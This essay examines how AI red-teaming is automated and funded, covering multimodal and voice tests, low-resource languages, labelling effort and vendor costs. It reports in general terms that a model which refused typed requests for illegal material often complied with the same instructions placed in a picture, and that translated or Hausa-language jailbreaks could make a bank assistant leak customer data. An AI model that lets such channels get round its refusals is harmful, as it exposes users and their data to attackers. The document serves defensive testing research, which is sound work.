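People still discover useful attacks here, but software can then repeat them. In one operation, Microsoft's team tried a variety of techniques and found that a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal material often complied when the instructions were in a picture. garak now includes a ready-made test of the same general kind, so a company doesn't need a red team to repeat the discovery.

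This work seems less advanced than the totals in Dreadnode's catalogue imply. Only one of the listed attack methods is specifically multimodal, and three of the 38 groups of transformations deal with images, audio and video. Adding more groups would be straightforward. Attacks that depend on what a picture means, rather than on changes to the file, will take longer because the tool has to find or generate a suitable scene and then check that the target interpreted it correctly.

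Real voices are harder to replace. The volunteers who recorded RedVox read harmful requests aloud, and their main contribution was their voices. Synthetic speech may become a good substitute, but testers can confirm that only by comparing it with recordings of real speakers. They will therefore need some volunteers even if software eventually generates most of the speech.

Tone also affects what counts as a safe reply. A caller might be crying while asking a routine question about closing an account. A transcript would leave out the crying, so people have to listen to the call to judge whether the assistant responded acceptably. For their judgments to be consistent, someone first has to describe an acceptable response.

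Microsoft's work on distressed users offers a model for this. The team was writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible effects on the user by severity. With guidelines like these, software could play the distressed user and a judge could score many of the replies. Clinicians would still have to check whether the simulated distress was realistic.

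### Low-resource languages

People have the most to do in low-resource languages, at least for now, though some of the gap should shrink as models improve. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the models' safety training only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. But Chinese, Spanish and Dutch all have plenty of text, and the team calls for further study of languages with less.

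The evidence that red-teaming needs native speakers to carry out the attacks is weak. They outperformed a fixed script in Marx and Dunaiski's experiment, but this may have been because they could react to the model's replies, which automated attackers can now do too.

An automated attacker still has to write the language well, and a judge has to understand it. Models are worst at both in the languages where human testers are hardest to find. A tool that uses one model to write Hausa attacks and another to score them may fail at either step without anyone noticing. Native speakers can check for these failures by reading a sample of both the attacks and the replies.

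The labelling is manageable. If a fifth of attacks succeed, about 680 human labels are enough to estimate the attack success rate in one language to within three percentage points, without any automated judge. At an assumed two minutes per label, that is about 23 hours of work for one person. Fifty languages would take roughly 1,130 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

But the bank needs speakers of all 50 languages, preferably several of each because reviewers disagree. It also has to redo some of the labeling when it changes models, because the old labels describe the old model's replies.

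Translation won't provide local definitions of harm, so a native speaker has to explain that a phrase is a slur, or that a message resembles a scam now spreading through churches. Software can then generate many versions of each example. As models learn from more local text, they will recognise more of these harms without help, but slang and scams keep changing, and a model can't learn about a new one until someone has written or spoken about it.

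### Costs and who pays

A gap that engineers could close may stay open because nobody expects to earn enough by closing it. Suppose a vendor spends $50,000 a year writing Hausa tests, paying reviewers and keeping the tests current. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) surveyed 16 tools and found only one commercial vendor that publishes its prices, Enkrypt AI, whose paid plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month. At those prices, the vendor would need 28 extra customers on the cheaper plan, or three on the more expensive one, to cover the cost of the Hausa tests. By contrast, it can spread the cost of English tests over nearly every customer.

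Free tools reduce software costs, but testing still costs money. Ten of the 16 tools are open source, including garak and PyRIT. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. If each call to the target counts as one probe, a plan of 750,000 calls across three input channels and 50 languages would take more than six years on that allowance, and the testing team would still have to pay native speakers.

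Commercial money is going to agents. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode so that its platform could monitor and test AI agents (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The reported price for the two was $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

The External Red Team Alliance works on a much smaller scale. Pistorius (2026) and NYU (2026) each report a gift of $25,000 to their university's research group. If all 18 laboratories received the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total, less than a thousandth of CrowdStrike's reported price. These sums suggest that agent testing will improve sooner than testing in languages whose speakers buy little software, although buying two companies is very different from funding research, and the laboratories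 can spend the gifts on any research they like.

Labelling can also distress the people who do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see a great deal of disturbing material and need both mental-health support and a way to step back. Automated judges can reduce that exposure by leaving people only a sample to read. When a language has only one available reviewer, that person gets less relief because nobody can take over when they need a break.

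Some gaps deserve less money than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. By that standard, a bank might reasonably put off testing attacks that require a lot of computing and full access to the model. It should still test translated requests and text in pictures, because these cost an attacker almost nothing.

Companies also have more reason to pay for some language tests than for others. If an attacker can use Hausa to make a bank's assistant disclose English-speaking customers' balances, the bank benefits from Hausa jailbreak tests even if it has no Hausa-speaking customers. A test for bad advice about a scam aimed at Hausa speakers protects mainly those speakers, so a bank without such customers has little reason to pay for it. Public institutes can pay for this work instead, as Kenya's did when it wrote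 ten fraud tasks for the governments' joint test.
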